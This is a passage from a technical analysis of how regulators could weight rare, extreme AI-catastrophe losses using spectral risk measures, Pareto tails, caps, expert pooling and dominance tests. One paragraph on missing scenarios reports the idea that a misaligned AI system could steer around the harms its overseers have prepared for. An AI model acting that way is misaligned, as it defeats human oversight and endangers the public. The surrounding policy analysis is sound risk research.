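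Whether expected shortfall ranks a larger, rarer disaster as worse than a smaller, likelier one depends on what other dangers the regulator is considering. Suppose the regulator's list already includes B's 1% chance of losing $1,000 billion, and no two catastrophes can happen in the same year. Adding the 0.01% chance of losing $10,000 billion raises expected shortfall at 99% by $90 billion. Adding the 1% chance of losing $100 billion doesn't raise it at all, because B's catastrophe already fills the worst 1% of cases.

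Under power weighting with a = 0.5, the multiplier keeps growing as the probability falls. It is 10 for a chance of 1%, 1,000 for one in a million and about 32,000 for one in a billion. Power weights reflect a growing dread of rarer and larger disasters, but the probabilities in this range are little more than guesses. If an expert can't tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance, the power-weighted figure is uncertain by a factor of about 32. The expected loss is uncertain by a factor of 1,000, but it is a much smaller number.

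Both kinds of weighting involve an arbitrary choice. Under expected shortfall, aversion stops growing at a chance of 1%, while under power weights it never stops growing, and a regulator has to justify whichever they pick.

### Infinite figures

A Pareto loss has a minimum m and a tail exponent α. (Here α has nothing to do with the level of expected shortfall.) For any x above m,

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

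A smaller exponent means a fatter tail. With α = 1.5, a loss ten times as large is about 32 times less likely.

Power weighting raises this probability to the power a. Writing γ for 1/a, so that a larger γ means more aversion, the weighted probability is (m/x)^(α/γ). This is another Pareto tail with a smaller exponent, and the spectral figure is its average:

ρ(X) = m + ∫ₘ^∞ (m/x)^(α/γ) dx = mα / (α − γ)

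The figure is finite only if γ is below α. As γ approaches α, the weights grow almost as fast as the probabilities shrink, and the figure rises without limit.

The next table sets α at 1.5. Its last column uses a new variant of B, who still sees a 1% chance of a catastrophe but thinks it would cost at least $333 billion, with a Pareto tail above that. The mean severity is again $1,000 billion, so the expected loss is the same as for the original B.

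| γ | a | Pareto loss | B, certain of the damage ($ billion) | B, with a Pareto tail ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3m | 10 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 5m | 22 | 36 |
| 1.4 | 0.71 | 15m | 37 | 186 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | Infinite | 46 | Infinite |

Raising aversion slightly, from γ = 1.4 to γ = 1.5, changes the figure from $186 billion to infinity. The weighting with a = 0.5, which matches the Dutch rule for industrial accidents, has γ = 2, so it also gives an infinite figure.

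Lowering B's chance of catastrophe from 1% to one in a million would shrink any finite figure but leave an infinite one infinite. Pooling doesn't fix this either, because a single expert with such a tail makes the pooled figure infinite, even with only 1% of the trust.

The result is just as sensitive to the exponent. With γ = 1.4, the figure is 8m if α is 1.6, 15m if α is 1.5 and 29m if α is 1.45. To estimate α this precisely, an analyst would need a long record of large losses, and there is no such record for AI catastrophes.

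A regulator who relies on simulation may not notice the problem, because a simulation always produces a finite number. For a Pareto loss with α = 1.5 and power weights with a = 0.5, the simulated figure would average about 24m with 10,000 simulated years and about 55m with a million. A larger simulation normally brings the estimate closer to the true value, but here the true value is infinite, so the estimate keeps growing.

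### When the figure is finite

Whether the spectral figure is finite depends on both the weights and the losses. Pichler gives a general condition. Let p and q be above 1, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The figure is finite if the integral of φ(u)^q is finite and the loss has a finite *p-th moment*, meaning that the loss raised to the power p has a finite average. If the weights are bounded, a finite expected loss is enough.

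One of Pichler's examples is the weighting function 1/(2√(1 − u)), which is power weighting with a = 0.5. The integral of φ(u)^q is finite for every q below 2 but not for q = 2. The condition therefore requires a finite moment of some order above 2, so a finite variance alone doesn't guarantee a finite figure. More generally, power weighting requires a finite moment of some order above γ. A Pareto loss has finite moments of every order below α, so the condition agrees with the formula in the previous section.

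The Wang transform is much safer in this respect. Its weights grow more slowly than any power of 1/(1 − u), so it gives a finite figure for every Pareto tail with an exponent above 1. If the exponent is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite, and so is every spectral risk measure, since none can be below the expected loss.

Carpenter and colleagues assume that the catastrophe loss X has a finite mean and a finite *moment-generating function*, the average of e^(sX), for every s in a range around zero. This average is finite for positive s only if the tail shrinks at least exponentially, so the assumption rules out Pareto tails. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) defines a fat tail as one for which this function is infinite.

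Carpenter and colleagues don't need the assumption to calculate expected loss, which requires only a finite mean. But they also penalize errors in the estimated variance, and the variance of a Pareto loss is infinite if the exponent is 2 or less. They say elsewhere that their approach can handle catastrophes with "massive extrema", and they cite research on such losses. Anyone who adds power weights to their framework has to specify the shape of the tail, because it determines whether the result is finite.

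Weitzman's definition of a fat tail also doesn't determine when a spectral figure becomes infinite. A lognormal loss has a fat tail by that definition, but power weighting always gives it a finite figure because all its moments are finite.

### The maximum loss

The usual cure for an infinite figure is a maximum loss, M. For a Pareto loss with α = 1.5 and power weights with a = 0.5, the figure is then

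m × (4(M/m)^¼ − 3)

| Maximum loss | Expected loss | Expected shortfall, 99% | Power, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000m | 2.9m | 58m | 19m |
| 10,000m | 3.0m | 63m | 37m |
| 100,000m | 3.0m | 64m | 68m |
| 1,000,000m | 3.0m | 64m | 123m |
| None | 3.0m | 65m | Infinite |

The maximum hardly affects the expected loss, and above 10,000m it hardly affects expected shortfall either. Raising the maximum from 100,000m to 1,000,000m adds 55m to the power-weighted figure, all of it from losses above 100,000m, which have a probability of about one in 30 million.

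Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, names these patterns using the example of planners who decide how far from a fault line people may build. The planners first consider earthquakes with at least a 1% yearly chance, then repeat the analysis with 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If including rarer earthquakes changes the safe distance but it eventually settles, the problem has *weak tail dominance*. If the distance keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, the problem has *strong tail dominance* and no best policy exists. In the table, expected shortfall shows weak tail dominance and power weighting shows strong.

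An insurer can choose its maximum loss by writing a limit into the contract. According to CSIS, specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover. Suppose an insurer covers the first $50 million of B's catastrophe. With a = 0.5, its figure is $5 million whether B is certain of the size of the damage or expects a Pareto tail. The insurer needs to know only the chance that its layer pays out, because it doesn't cover losses above $50 million.

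Without such limits, AI is very hard to insure. CSIS cites a standard list of nine criteria for insurability, and generative AI fails three outright, including the one on maximum possible loss. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the AI developer Anthropic, in the prospectus it published on October 26, 2026, before its planned sale of shares, warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that insurers may also lack the expertise.

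*Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without a stated limit. In practice, a company can't pay more than it has, so any remaining losses fall on the victims or the government.

A contractual limit therefore changes who bears a loss without making the loss smaller. When insurers and the public share one catastrophe, their spectral figures add up to the figure for the total loss. If the total figure is infinite and the insurers' figure is finite, the public's figure must be infinite. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for AI losses that private insurers can't absorb. Congress could limit what the government pays under the backstop, but a regulator measuring the harm to the public shouldn't use that limit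 as the maximum loss.

Pooling may not help insurers when losses have the fattest tails. Normally, a company prefers small shares of many independent risks to all of one. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) shows that many decision-makers, including a risk-averse one with limited liability, would strictly prefer not to spread Pareto losses whose exponent is 1 or less. Nobody knows whether AI losses belong to this class, but if they do, adding more insurers to a pool could make each of them worse off.

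Purely financial losses do have a natural maximum, because people can't lose more than they own. But it isn't obvious what to count, and experts on AI can do little to settle the question. Existing property worldwide might be worth some hundreds of trillions of dollars, and lost future income could add far more. If m is $1 billion, raising the maximum from $100 trillion to $1,000 trillion raises the power-weighted figure from $68 billion to $123 billion.

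### Pricing mass death

Losses no longer have a natural maximum once they include human lives. Economists usually price a risk of death by the *value of a statistical life*, which they infer from what people pay to make their lives slightly safer. Someone who would give up 1% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death values a statistical life at 100 years of consumption. Weitzman uses this figure as a rough estimate.

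Suppose the world consumes $100 trillion a year and each death is valued at 100 years of average consumption. The death of everyone would then cost $10,000 trillion, and the death of a tenth of humanity $1,000 trillion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert's forecast for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity works out to about 0.14% a year if AI progress is rapid. The expected loss is then at least $1.4 trillion a year. Power weighting with a = 0.5 raises this to $37 trillion, about 29 times the pooled figure for experts A, B and C.

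The price of a life is now one of the most important numbers in the calculation, and it is very uncertain. Weitzman wants a value for civilization or even for life on Earth, says that the conventional estimates may be much too small for this purpose, and hopes at most to be right within a factor of ten. A spectral figure is proportional to the losses, so a tenfold error in the price causes a tenfold error in the figure. If a life were priced at 1,000 years of consumption per person, the power-weighted figure would be about $370 trillion a year.

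A spectral figure of $370 trillion a year has no practical meaning. It is supposed to be the certain loss that would be as bad as the risk, but the world consumes only $100 trillion a year and can't lose more than that. A reserve fund would also be useless after extinction, because nobody would be left to compensate. For such a disaster, a dollar figure can at most guide spending on prevention, and that spending has a limit.

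The method of pricing extinction is doubtful too. It takes the value people reveal they place on a small risk to themselves, when everyone else would survive, and multiplies it by the world's population. This leaves out whatever else is lost when nobody survives, including all future generations. Some people would therefore put a far higher price on extinction, or refuse to price it.

Setting the price of extinction at infinity doesn't help, because every weighting would then give an infinite figure for any chance of extinction above zero. A safety measure that cut the chance from 1% to one in a million would appear to achieve nothing. Carpenter and colleagues call it naive to put an infinite or massive loss on a single imagined event, because the risks of AI might then greatly outweigh any benefit. A more workable approach is to leave extinction out of the dollar figure and state its probability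 separately. Officials would still have to weigh that probability against the money, but they would do so openly instead of through a price that someone chose for the formula.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem and Nordhaus's reply

Economists have had a similar argument about climate change. Weitzman's *dismal theorem* concerns expected utility instead of spectral weights, but it also depends on whether probabilities shrink faster than harm grows.

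Weitzman asks how much consumption people should give up today for one more unit in a future that may include a climate catastrophe. The poorer people are in that future, the more the extra unit is worth. If future growth follows a bell curve with a known spread, the answer is finite. But people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and allowing for this turns the bell curve into a *Student-t distribution*. The two look almost the same in the middle, but the tail of the Student-t shrinks only as a power of the distance from the center. The value of the extra unit grows exponentially as growth falls, so its average is infinite. Any finite number of further observations leaves it infinite.

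To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a floor on consumption, which he derives from the value of a statistical life. If a life is valued at 100 years of consumption, a common estimate of risk aversion puts the floor at 1% of today's consumption. At 1,000 years, the floor is 0.1%. By his theorem, the amount people should give up today rises without limit as the value of a statistical life does.

Weitzman denies that a cutoff solves the problem, because the answer then depends on "artificial constraints or parameters that we really do not understand". The maximum losses of 100,000m and 1,000,000m in the spectral example are such constraints. Part of his argument also applies directly to experts on AI, who may offer a thin-tailed curve while being unsure how wide it should be. Allowing for that doubt makes the tail fatter, and under power weighting the resulting figure could become infinite.

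Nordhaus objects first to the assumption that harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Suppose an asteroid might hit the Earth and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Weitzman's assumption implies that society should pay even if the probability of impact has a million zeros after the decimal point. Societies accept tiny risks of destruction when removing them would be ruinously expensive. This is a strong objection to any unlimited valuation of catastrophe, including power weights on an unlimited tail.

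Besides a fat tail, the theorem also requires sufficiently high risk aversion. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the coefficient of risk aversion has to exceed the tail exponent by at least one. He estimated the exponent from economic disasters, including falls in output over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The main estimates ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5. With an exponent of 3, the coefficient would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

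These exponents can't simply replace the α in the spectral formula, because they describe how close a country's output came to zero, not how many dollars an event could cost worldwide. The worst cases were mostly wars, revolutions and commodity price collapses, in countries that could still get outside help.

Nordhaus also looks for evidence that would limit the tail. He concludes from 400,000 years of ice-core data on temperature and carbon dioxide that doubling carbon dioxide would probably warm the Earth by no more than about 12°C. This limit has a physical basis, so it answers Weitzman's complaint about artificial cutoffs, at least for temperature. There is no comparable record from which to estimate a limit on losses from AI.

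Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagree about how to combine studies. Weitzman averaged the 95% quantiles of 22 climate studies and got 7°C. Nordhaus replies that this is correct only if all the studies rely on the same data. If they contain independent evidence, an analyst should combine the whole distributions before taking the quantile, and the combined distribution can be much narrower than those of most individual studies. AI experts share much of their evidence, so a regulator has less reason to expect their combined estimate to be narrower.

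Finally, Nordhaus points out that the theorem includes no policies. If nothing could stop the very worst asteroids, they would be irrelevant to a decision about asteroid defence, even if they dominated the expected loss. Likewise, a regulator can't use an infinite risk figure to choose between AI safety measures, because the figure may be infinite with or without each measure.

Nordhaus concludes that nobody has yet found a real case of strong tail dominance, but lists asteroids and "robotic enslavement" among the possibilities that justify attention to tail events. Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind the approach than to its technical details. Both agree that tails can matter a great deal, but they disagree about whether evidence can limit them. Nordhaus had ice cores and decades of economic data to work with for climate change, but an AI regulator has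 neither, so Weitzman's warning about arbitrary cutoffs is harder to dismiss for AI.

### Scenarios that nobody wrote

So far, the regulator has had at least a rough description of each danger. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those they have imagined and those that "God alone knows". Writing more scenarios moves some events from the last group into the second, but the estimate still leaves out those that remain. Changing the weights can't correct for this, because they only determine how much each listed loss counts.

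Suppose the regulator's list contains only B's catastrophe, but there is also a 0.1% chance of a $10,000 billion loss from something nobody has thought of. The two losses can't happen in the same year.

| Figure ($ billion) | Listed scenario only | With the missing scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 10 | 20 |
| Power, a = 0.5 | 100 | 390 |
| Expected shortfall, 99% | 1,000 | 1,900 |

The omission halves the expected loss but cuts the power-weighted figure by almost three quarters. Missing scenarios are therefore a larger problem for a regulator averse to rare disasters than for a risk-neutral one. No weighting of the listed losses can produce the true expected shortfall of $1,900 billion, because the result can't exceed the largest listed loss, which is $1,000 billion.

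A cautious regulator might try to compensate with stronger aversion, lowering a from 0.5 to about 0.2, which would raise the listed figure to roughly $390 billion. But the same change would also raise the figure for a well-understood danger, such as a 1% chance of a $100 billion flood, from $10 billion to about $40 billion, even though nothing is missing from the flood estimate. One parameter can't represent both aversion to disaster and doubts about the list.

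The gaps in the list are unlikely to be random. Carpenter and colleagues warn that writers may favour catastrophes that resemble past ones, that are especially dramatic, or that their own profession understands best. They add that a misaligned AI system, meaning one whose aims conflict with those of its overseers, might avoid the harms people have prepared for and choose others, a possibility that hardly exists for earthquakes. Publishing a scenario could then make a different catastrophe more likely, so they suggest keeping some scenarios secret, although this would make it harder for experts to share and combine estimates.

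A long list of scenarios may also create false confidence. Carpenter and colleagues note that an analyst who has written many scenarios may underestimate the remaining risk, while one who has written none may naively assume that the unknown risk is very large. They argue that even biased speculation is better than none if it keeps producing new scenarios. That is plausible for the expected loss, because each sound new estimate captures more of it, but less reassuring for a spectral figure, because a single missing catastrophe can outweigh everything on the list.

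The regulator could add an entry for catastrophes that no scenario describes, and ask the experts how likely such an event is and how large the loss might be. Without this entry, the calculation implicitly treats such events as impossible. But the experts would have little evidence for their estimates, which would have a large effect on the result. If the entry is a 0.01% chance of losing $10,000 billion, the power-weighted figure in the example is about $190 billion. Raising the chance to 0.1% increases the figure to $390 billion. A regulator who includes such an entry should publish the figure with and without it, so that others can see how much it contributes.

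## Testing whether a decision depends on the weights

A regulator can sometimes make a decision without settling how much weight the largest losses deserve. If the same option is better under every acceptable weighting function, the regulator can choose it. Otherwise, the regulator can calculate the *switching point*, the degree of risk aversion at which the better option changes.

### Two safeguards

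Suppose a regulator can fund only one of two hypothetical safeguards. Safeguard P removes a 2% yearly chance of losing $500 billion, and safeguard Q removes a 0.02% yearly chance of losing $20,000 billion. For simplicity, the table values each danger as if it were the only one.

| Weighting ($ billion) | P | Q | Better safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (expected loss) | 10 | 4 | P |
| Expected shortfall, 99% | 500 | 400 | P |
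| Expected shortfall, 99.5% | 500 | 800 | Q |
| Power, a = 0.9 | 15 | 9 | P |
| Power, a = 0.5 | 71 | 283 | Q |

Under expected shortfall, P's value never exceeds $500 billion, while Q's keeps rising as the tail narrows. The two are equal when the tail is the worst 0.8% of cases, so the switching point is the 99.2% level. Under power weighting, they are equal when 500 × 0.02^a = 20,000 × 0.0002^a, which simplifies to 100^a = 40. This puts the switching point at about a = 0.80, and Q is better when a is lower.

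If a regulator published only the two figures at the 99% level, P would look clearly better. The switching point shows that this result is fragile, since nobody has a reason to prefer 99% to 99.3% for AI catastrophes. But officials who favour values of a from 0.3 to 0.6 can all support Q without agreeing on one value.

Switching points in different families are hard to compare directly. One way to compare them is to calculate the figure each gives for expert B's 1% chance of losing $1,000 billion.

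| Family | Q is better when | B's figure at the switching point |
|---|---|---|
| Power | a is below 0.80 | $25 billion |
| Wang transform | θ is above 0.68 | $50 billion |
| Exponential | k is above 113 | $678 billion |
| Expected shortfall | the level is above 99.2% | $1,000 billion |

A regulator who would pay $100 billion to remove B's danger should choose Q if it uses power weights but P if it uses exponential weights. The choice depends on the values of g at 2% and 0.02%, which the regulator's attitude to a 1% chance doesn't determine. Q is better whenever g(0.02) is less than 40 times g(0.0002). The regulator can therefore ask its officials how many times worse a 2% chance of a loss is than a 0.02% chance of the same loss. A risk-neutral official would say 100, and any answer above 40 favours P.

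### Other inputs that can reverse the choice

The same test works for the probabilities. Under equal weights, Q becomes better if the chance of its danger is above 0.05% rather than the estimated 0.02%, so an underestimate by more than a factor of 2.5 would reverse the choice. Under power weighting with a = 0.5, Q stays better unless the chance is below 0.00125%, a sixteenth of the estimate. If experts disagreed about these chances as widely as A and C do about theirs, the choice of expert could reverse either result.

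Valuing each danger alone gives the right answer if the regulator faces only these two, because removing one leaves only the other. With more dangers, the regulator has to compare the total losses that remain. Suppose it also faces B's catastrophe, which neither safeguard affects, and no two of the three can happen in the same year. Expected shortfall at 99% is $1,380 billion after installing P and $1,000 billion after installing Q, so Q is now better at that level. The switching point falls from 99.2% to 98.2% for expected shortfall and rises from 0.80 to 0.83 for power weighting.

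### When every weighting function agrees

If one option is at least as good as another under every spectral risk measure, its loss is lower in the *increasing convex order*. A loss X is below a loss Y in this order if the average of f(X) is no higher than the average of f(Y) for every function f that rises with the loss and never becomes less steep. *On Vulnerability Conditional Risk Measures* (2024) gives an equivalent definition, in which the risk measure for X is no higher than the one for Y under every concave distortion function.

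Guan, Huang and Wang (2024) explain in *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance* that the order holds exactly when expected shortfall is no higher for X than for Y at every level, so nobody has to check all those functions. This fits the fact that every spectral measure is a mixture of expected shortfalls. If the losses take only a few values, checking a few levels is enough.

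Economists call the same comparison *second-order stochastic dominance* when it is applied to payoffs instead of losses. *Convex Order Beyond Dimension One* (2026) points out that a risk-averse person who follows expected utility theory will also accept the option with the lower loss, provided their initial wealth is the same either way. When one option dominates, expected utility theory and rank-based weighting therefore lead to the same choice, so the decision doesn't depend on the dispute between them.

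If the regulator values two all-or-nothing dangers separately, removing the one with both the higher expected loss and the higher possible loss is worth at least as much as removing the other under every weighting. P's danger has the higher expected loss, but Q's has the higher possible loss, so neither safeguard dominates. Q would dominate if its danger had a probability of at least 0.05%. Research that could distinguish 0.02% from 0.05% might therefore be more useful to this regulator than a debate about risk aversion.

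Dominance can also make disagreement among experts irrelevant. If one option dominates another under each expert's probabilities, it also dominates under the linear pool, however the regulator weights the experts. The reason is that the pooled average of f is a weighted average of the experts' averages. Quantile averaging also preserves dominance, because it averages the experts' expected shortfalls at each level.

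### How often dominance can settle an AI decision

Dominance will probably be rare when a regulator has to choose between safeguards against different dangers. One option dominates another only if its expected shortfall is no higher at every level, including levels so close to 100% that only the largest possible loss counts. Suppose the regulator could buy P for $1 billion a year while Q's danger remained. P would save $9 billion a year on average after its cost, but the worst possible year would cost $20,001 billion instead of $20,000 billion. Buying P therefore doesn't dominate doing nothing, and neither does any other safeguard with a guaranteed cost unless it also reduces the largest possible loss.

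Fat tails make dominance even harder to establish. If losses under two options follow Pareto distributions with different exponents, the option with the fatter tail is always worse at high enough levels, even if its average loss is much lower. The experts would therefore have to agree on which tail is fatter, and they have almost no data on that.

For some kinds of loss, the averages may be infinite. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collect estimates of the tail exponent from other fields, including 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses and 0.6 to 0.7 for both nuclear accidents and cyber losses. If the exponent is 1 or less, every spectral figure is infinite, so these figures can't show which of two such losses is worse. Capping the losses avoids this, but Chen and Wang warn that it can give misleading results.

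*First-order dominance*, a stricter test, still works when average losses are infinite. An option passes if its chance of exceeding any given loss is no higher than the other option's. A safeguard that blocks everything another one blocks, and more, passes if it costs no more. Dominance is therefore most useful for comparing versions of the same safeguard.

Dominance can easily fail, as an experiment on language models shows. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* compared models trained to limit different spectral measures of harm with a baseline trained to limit average harm. A separate model scored how harmful each answer was. The model trained on expected shortfall had a lower expected shortfall than the baseline but higher average harm, so neither dominated the other. The model trained with exponential weights did better than the baseline on both its own spectral measure and the average, though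 the difference in averages was small compared with the variation between training runs.

*Reference-Based Almost Stochastic Dominance Rules with Application in Risk-Averse Optimization* (2015) describes strict dominance as often unnecessarily conservative. One relaxed version, which it attributes to Noyan and Rudolf, checks expected shortfall over a narrower range of levels. If the regulator in the example checks only levels up to 99.9%, buying P for $1 billion passes easily. But the regulator should then state that it has chosen to ignore weightings that concentrate on the very worst outcomes.

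Mao, Wang and Wu (2022), in *Model Aggregation for Risk Evaluation and Robust Optimization*, also use dominance to merge several models into one cautious loss distribution before anyone chooses a risk measure. Applied to experts A, B and C, this method would give C's distribution, so it has the same drawback as using the highest expert figure.

### When the regulator knows only part of the weighting function

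Most regulators will be able to rule out some weighting functions but not choose a single one. *Robust* methods take the worst figure that any of the remaining functions gives.

In *Robust Spectral Risk Optimization When Information on Risk Spectrum Is Incomplete*, Wei Wang and Huifu Xu start from a best guess at the weighting function and consider every function within a certain distance of it. This suits a regulator who already has a rough answer, such as power weighting with *a* near 0.5. But the regulator also has to choose the distance, and a larger distance gives a higher figure. In later work, Wang and Xu apply a similar worst-case approach to the distortion function.

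Another approach is to ask an official to choose between pairs of risks and keep only the weighting functions that fit the answers. *Randomization of Spectral Risk Measure and Distributional Robustness* (Li, Tong and Xu, 2022) shows how this works for mixtures of expected shortfalls. Each answer limits the shares that the mixture can give to different levels. A computer can then find the worst case by *linear programming*, a standard method for maximizing a weighted sum within such limits.

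In their example, the mixture combines expected shortfall at the 33%, 66% and 99% levels. The three shares add up to 1, so the possible mixtures form a triangle. A simulated decision-maker with true shares of 30%, 30% and 40% chooses between randomly generated losses, and each choice cuts off part of the triangle. The published cuts leave about 62% of the triangle after one answer and 44% after two, so random questions narrow the possibilities fairly slowly. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) develops more effective ways to use such comparisons, for a model that also allows attitudes to depend on the size of a loss.

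A few well-chosen questions are enough for P and Q. Suppose an official says that a 1% chance of losing $1,000 billion is worse than losing $30 billion for certain but better than losing $100 billion for certain. Then g(0.01) is between 3% and 10%. The official also says that a 0.02% chance of the same loss is no worse than losing $0.9 billion for certain, so g(0.0002) is at most 0.09%. The table shows the range of possible values for each safeguard, given only these answers and that g is concave.

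| Answers so far ($ billion) | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 to 500 | 4 to 20,000 |
| About the 1% chance | 20 to 100 | 12 to 1,822 |
| About the 0.02% chance too | 20 to 45 | 12 to 18 |

After the answers about the 1% chance, Q's value could still be almost anything, because those answers barely constrain the weights on much rarer events. Given the last answer as well, P is better under every weighting function that fits, although the official never chose a family or a parameter. If the official had instead considered the 0.02% chance at least as bad as losing $5 billion for certain, Q would have been better under every function that fit.

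The middle row also shows a weakness of worst-case methods. A regulator who stopped there would choose Q, because its highest possible value is $1,822 billion and P's is $100 billion, even though P would be better under some of the remaining functions. When officials have answered few questions, these methods use nearly the strongest aversion they haven't ruled out, which favours safeguards against the rarest and largest disasters. The regulator should therefore check whether the same safeguard is better under all the remaining functions, and ask another question if it isn't.

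Officials may also contradict themselves, so that no weighting function fits all their answers. Li and colleagues deal with this by letting the weighting function vary at random, for instance with the state of the economy, and averaging the results. The average is still a spectral measure. But a contradiction may mean the official misunderstood a question, so the regulator should ask about it before averaging.

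### The case for doing without probabilities

All these tests assume that the experts have supplied probabilities. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that probability is often the wrong tool for AI catastrophes. Lohn distinguishes randomness from ignorance and holds that ignorance dominates in this field. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the brief in May 2026.

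Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. One side is known to have a star, so the *Belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the *Plausibility* is 4/6. The gap between the two values represents ignorance. A person asked for a single probability might say 1/3, based on the sides they have seen, which would hide the gap.

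For an AI catastrophe, each expert supplies three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. An analyst who considers an expert only 30% reliable multiplies that expert's C and N by 0.3 and adds the amount removed to I.

To combine two experts' estimates, the analyst multiplies their numbers and sorts the products into agreement, conflict and ignorance. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and 85% certain of none, and the other is 20% and 80% certain. The product is 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe, and the remaining 0.29 is conflict. *Yager's rule* treats the conflict as ignorance. *Dempster's rule* removes it and rescales the rest to total 1, so 0.03 becomes 0.042. If the experts are interpreting the same evidence, Lohn recommends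 *logarithmic pooling* instead, which takes the geometric mean of their numbers and rescales the results to total 1.

| What the experts mean by 15% and 20% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
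| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

The same two percentages can therefore give a Plausibility anywhere from 4% to 100%. Some of this variation is useful, because it shows that the experts' percentages were ambiguous. The rest comes from the analyst's choice of rule and reliability. Dempster's and Yager's rules also assume that the experts are independent, which AI experts usually aren't. Lohn acknowledges that the variety of rules and their sometimes strange results are an important shortcoming.

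The best argument for the method is that it can show where experts disagree. In an earlier study, sceptics gave an AI-caused existential catastrophe a probability of 0.1%, and concerned experts gave it 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief, 0.05%. The sceptics could be 49.95% certain that there will be no catastrophe, and the concerned group only 0.15% certain. The groups would then differ only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they don't know, which a regulator who saw only the two probabilities would miss.

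But the brief covers only whether a catastrophe happens, not how large the loss would be, so the regulator can't use it to decide whether to buy P or Q. The regulator would need Belief and Plausibility for every size of loss, which would be much harder to get than answers to the two extra questions Lohn proposes. It would also need a rule for choosing between P and Q based on those values.

*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) reviews such rules. One calculates a lower expected value from Belief and an upper one from Plausibility. Suppose P's danger has a Belief of 1% and a Plausibility of 10%, and Q's has 0.01% and 5%. P's expected loss then ranges from $5 billion to $50 billion, and Q's from $2 billion to $1,000 billion. P has the higher lower figure but Q has the higher upper one, so the choice depends on how a regulator weights them. A weighted average would favour Q if the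 upper figures got more than about 0.3% of the weight.

Like a spectral risk measure, the upper figure uses Wang's method of adding up thin layers of loss, but it replaces the distorted probability g(S(x)) with Plausibility. The markup therefore reflects what the experts don't know rather than how risk-averse the regulator is. If nobody can rule out either catastrophe, both have a Plausibility near 1, so a regulator who uses the upper figures will rank them almost entirely by size.

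Converting the three numbers back into one probability also requires an assumption. Lohn divides C by C + N, which gives 1/3 for the die. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give 5/12. For an expert with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996, the first method gives 25% and the second nearly 50%, though the expert claims to know almost nothing.

The brief is therefore more useful as a supplement to probabilities than as a replacement. Its two questions, how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one, are easy to ask. The answers could help a regulator decide how much to trust each expert, or where more research might narrow the experts' disagreement.

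### What to publish with the figure

Suppose the regulator is deciding whether to spend $300 billion a year on a measure that would remove the whole danger that A, B and C describe. It uses power weighting with a = 0.5 and trusts the three experts equally. An honest report would include at least the following:

- **Each expert's figure:** $3 billion for A, $100 billion for B and $2,236 billion for C. The pooled figure is $1,303 billion, and the pooled expected loss is $170 billion.
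- **The share from the worst 1% of cases:** 77% of the pooled figure, compared with 59% of the expected loss.
- **The cap:** the calculation includes no loss above $10,000 billion, which is C's estimate. The report should give the reason for this limit and the results with a higher and a lower one.
- **The switching points:** the values of a at which the measure stops being worth its cost, for each expert and for each cap.

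| Estimate used | The measure is worth $300 billion a year if |
|---|---|
| A alone | Never |
| B alone | a is below 0.26 |
| C alone | Always |
| All three, pooled | a is below 0.86 |
| Pooled, with losses capped at $1,000 billion | a is below 0.31 |
| Pooled, with C's loss raised to $100,000 billion | Always |

The other rows show that the pooled result depends on C, although it looks secure because the measure is worth buying even with mild risk aversion. Someone who believes A should reject the measure however risk-averse they are, while someone who believes C should accept it even if they are risk-neutral.

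The regulator can also report the minimum share of trust C needs for the measure to be worth its cost, with the rest divided equally between A and B. That share is about 60% under equal weights and about 1.25% under power weighting with a = 0.5. An official who thinks C is probably wrong could therefore still support the measure, but only by accepting the degree of aversion that a = 0.5 represents.
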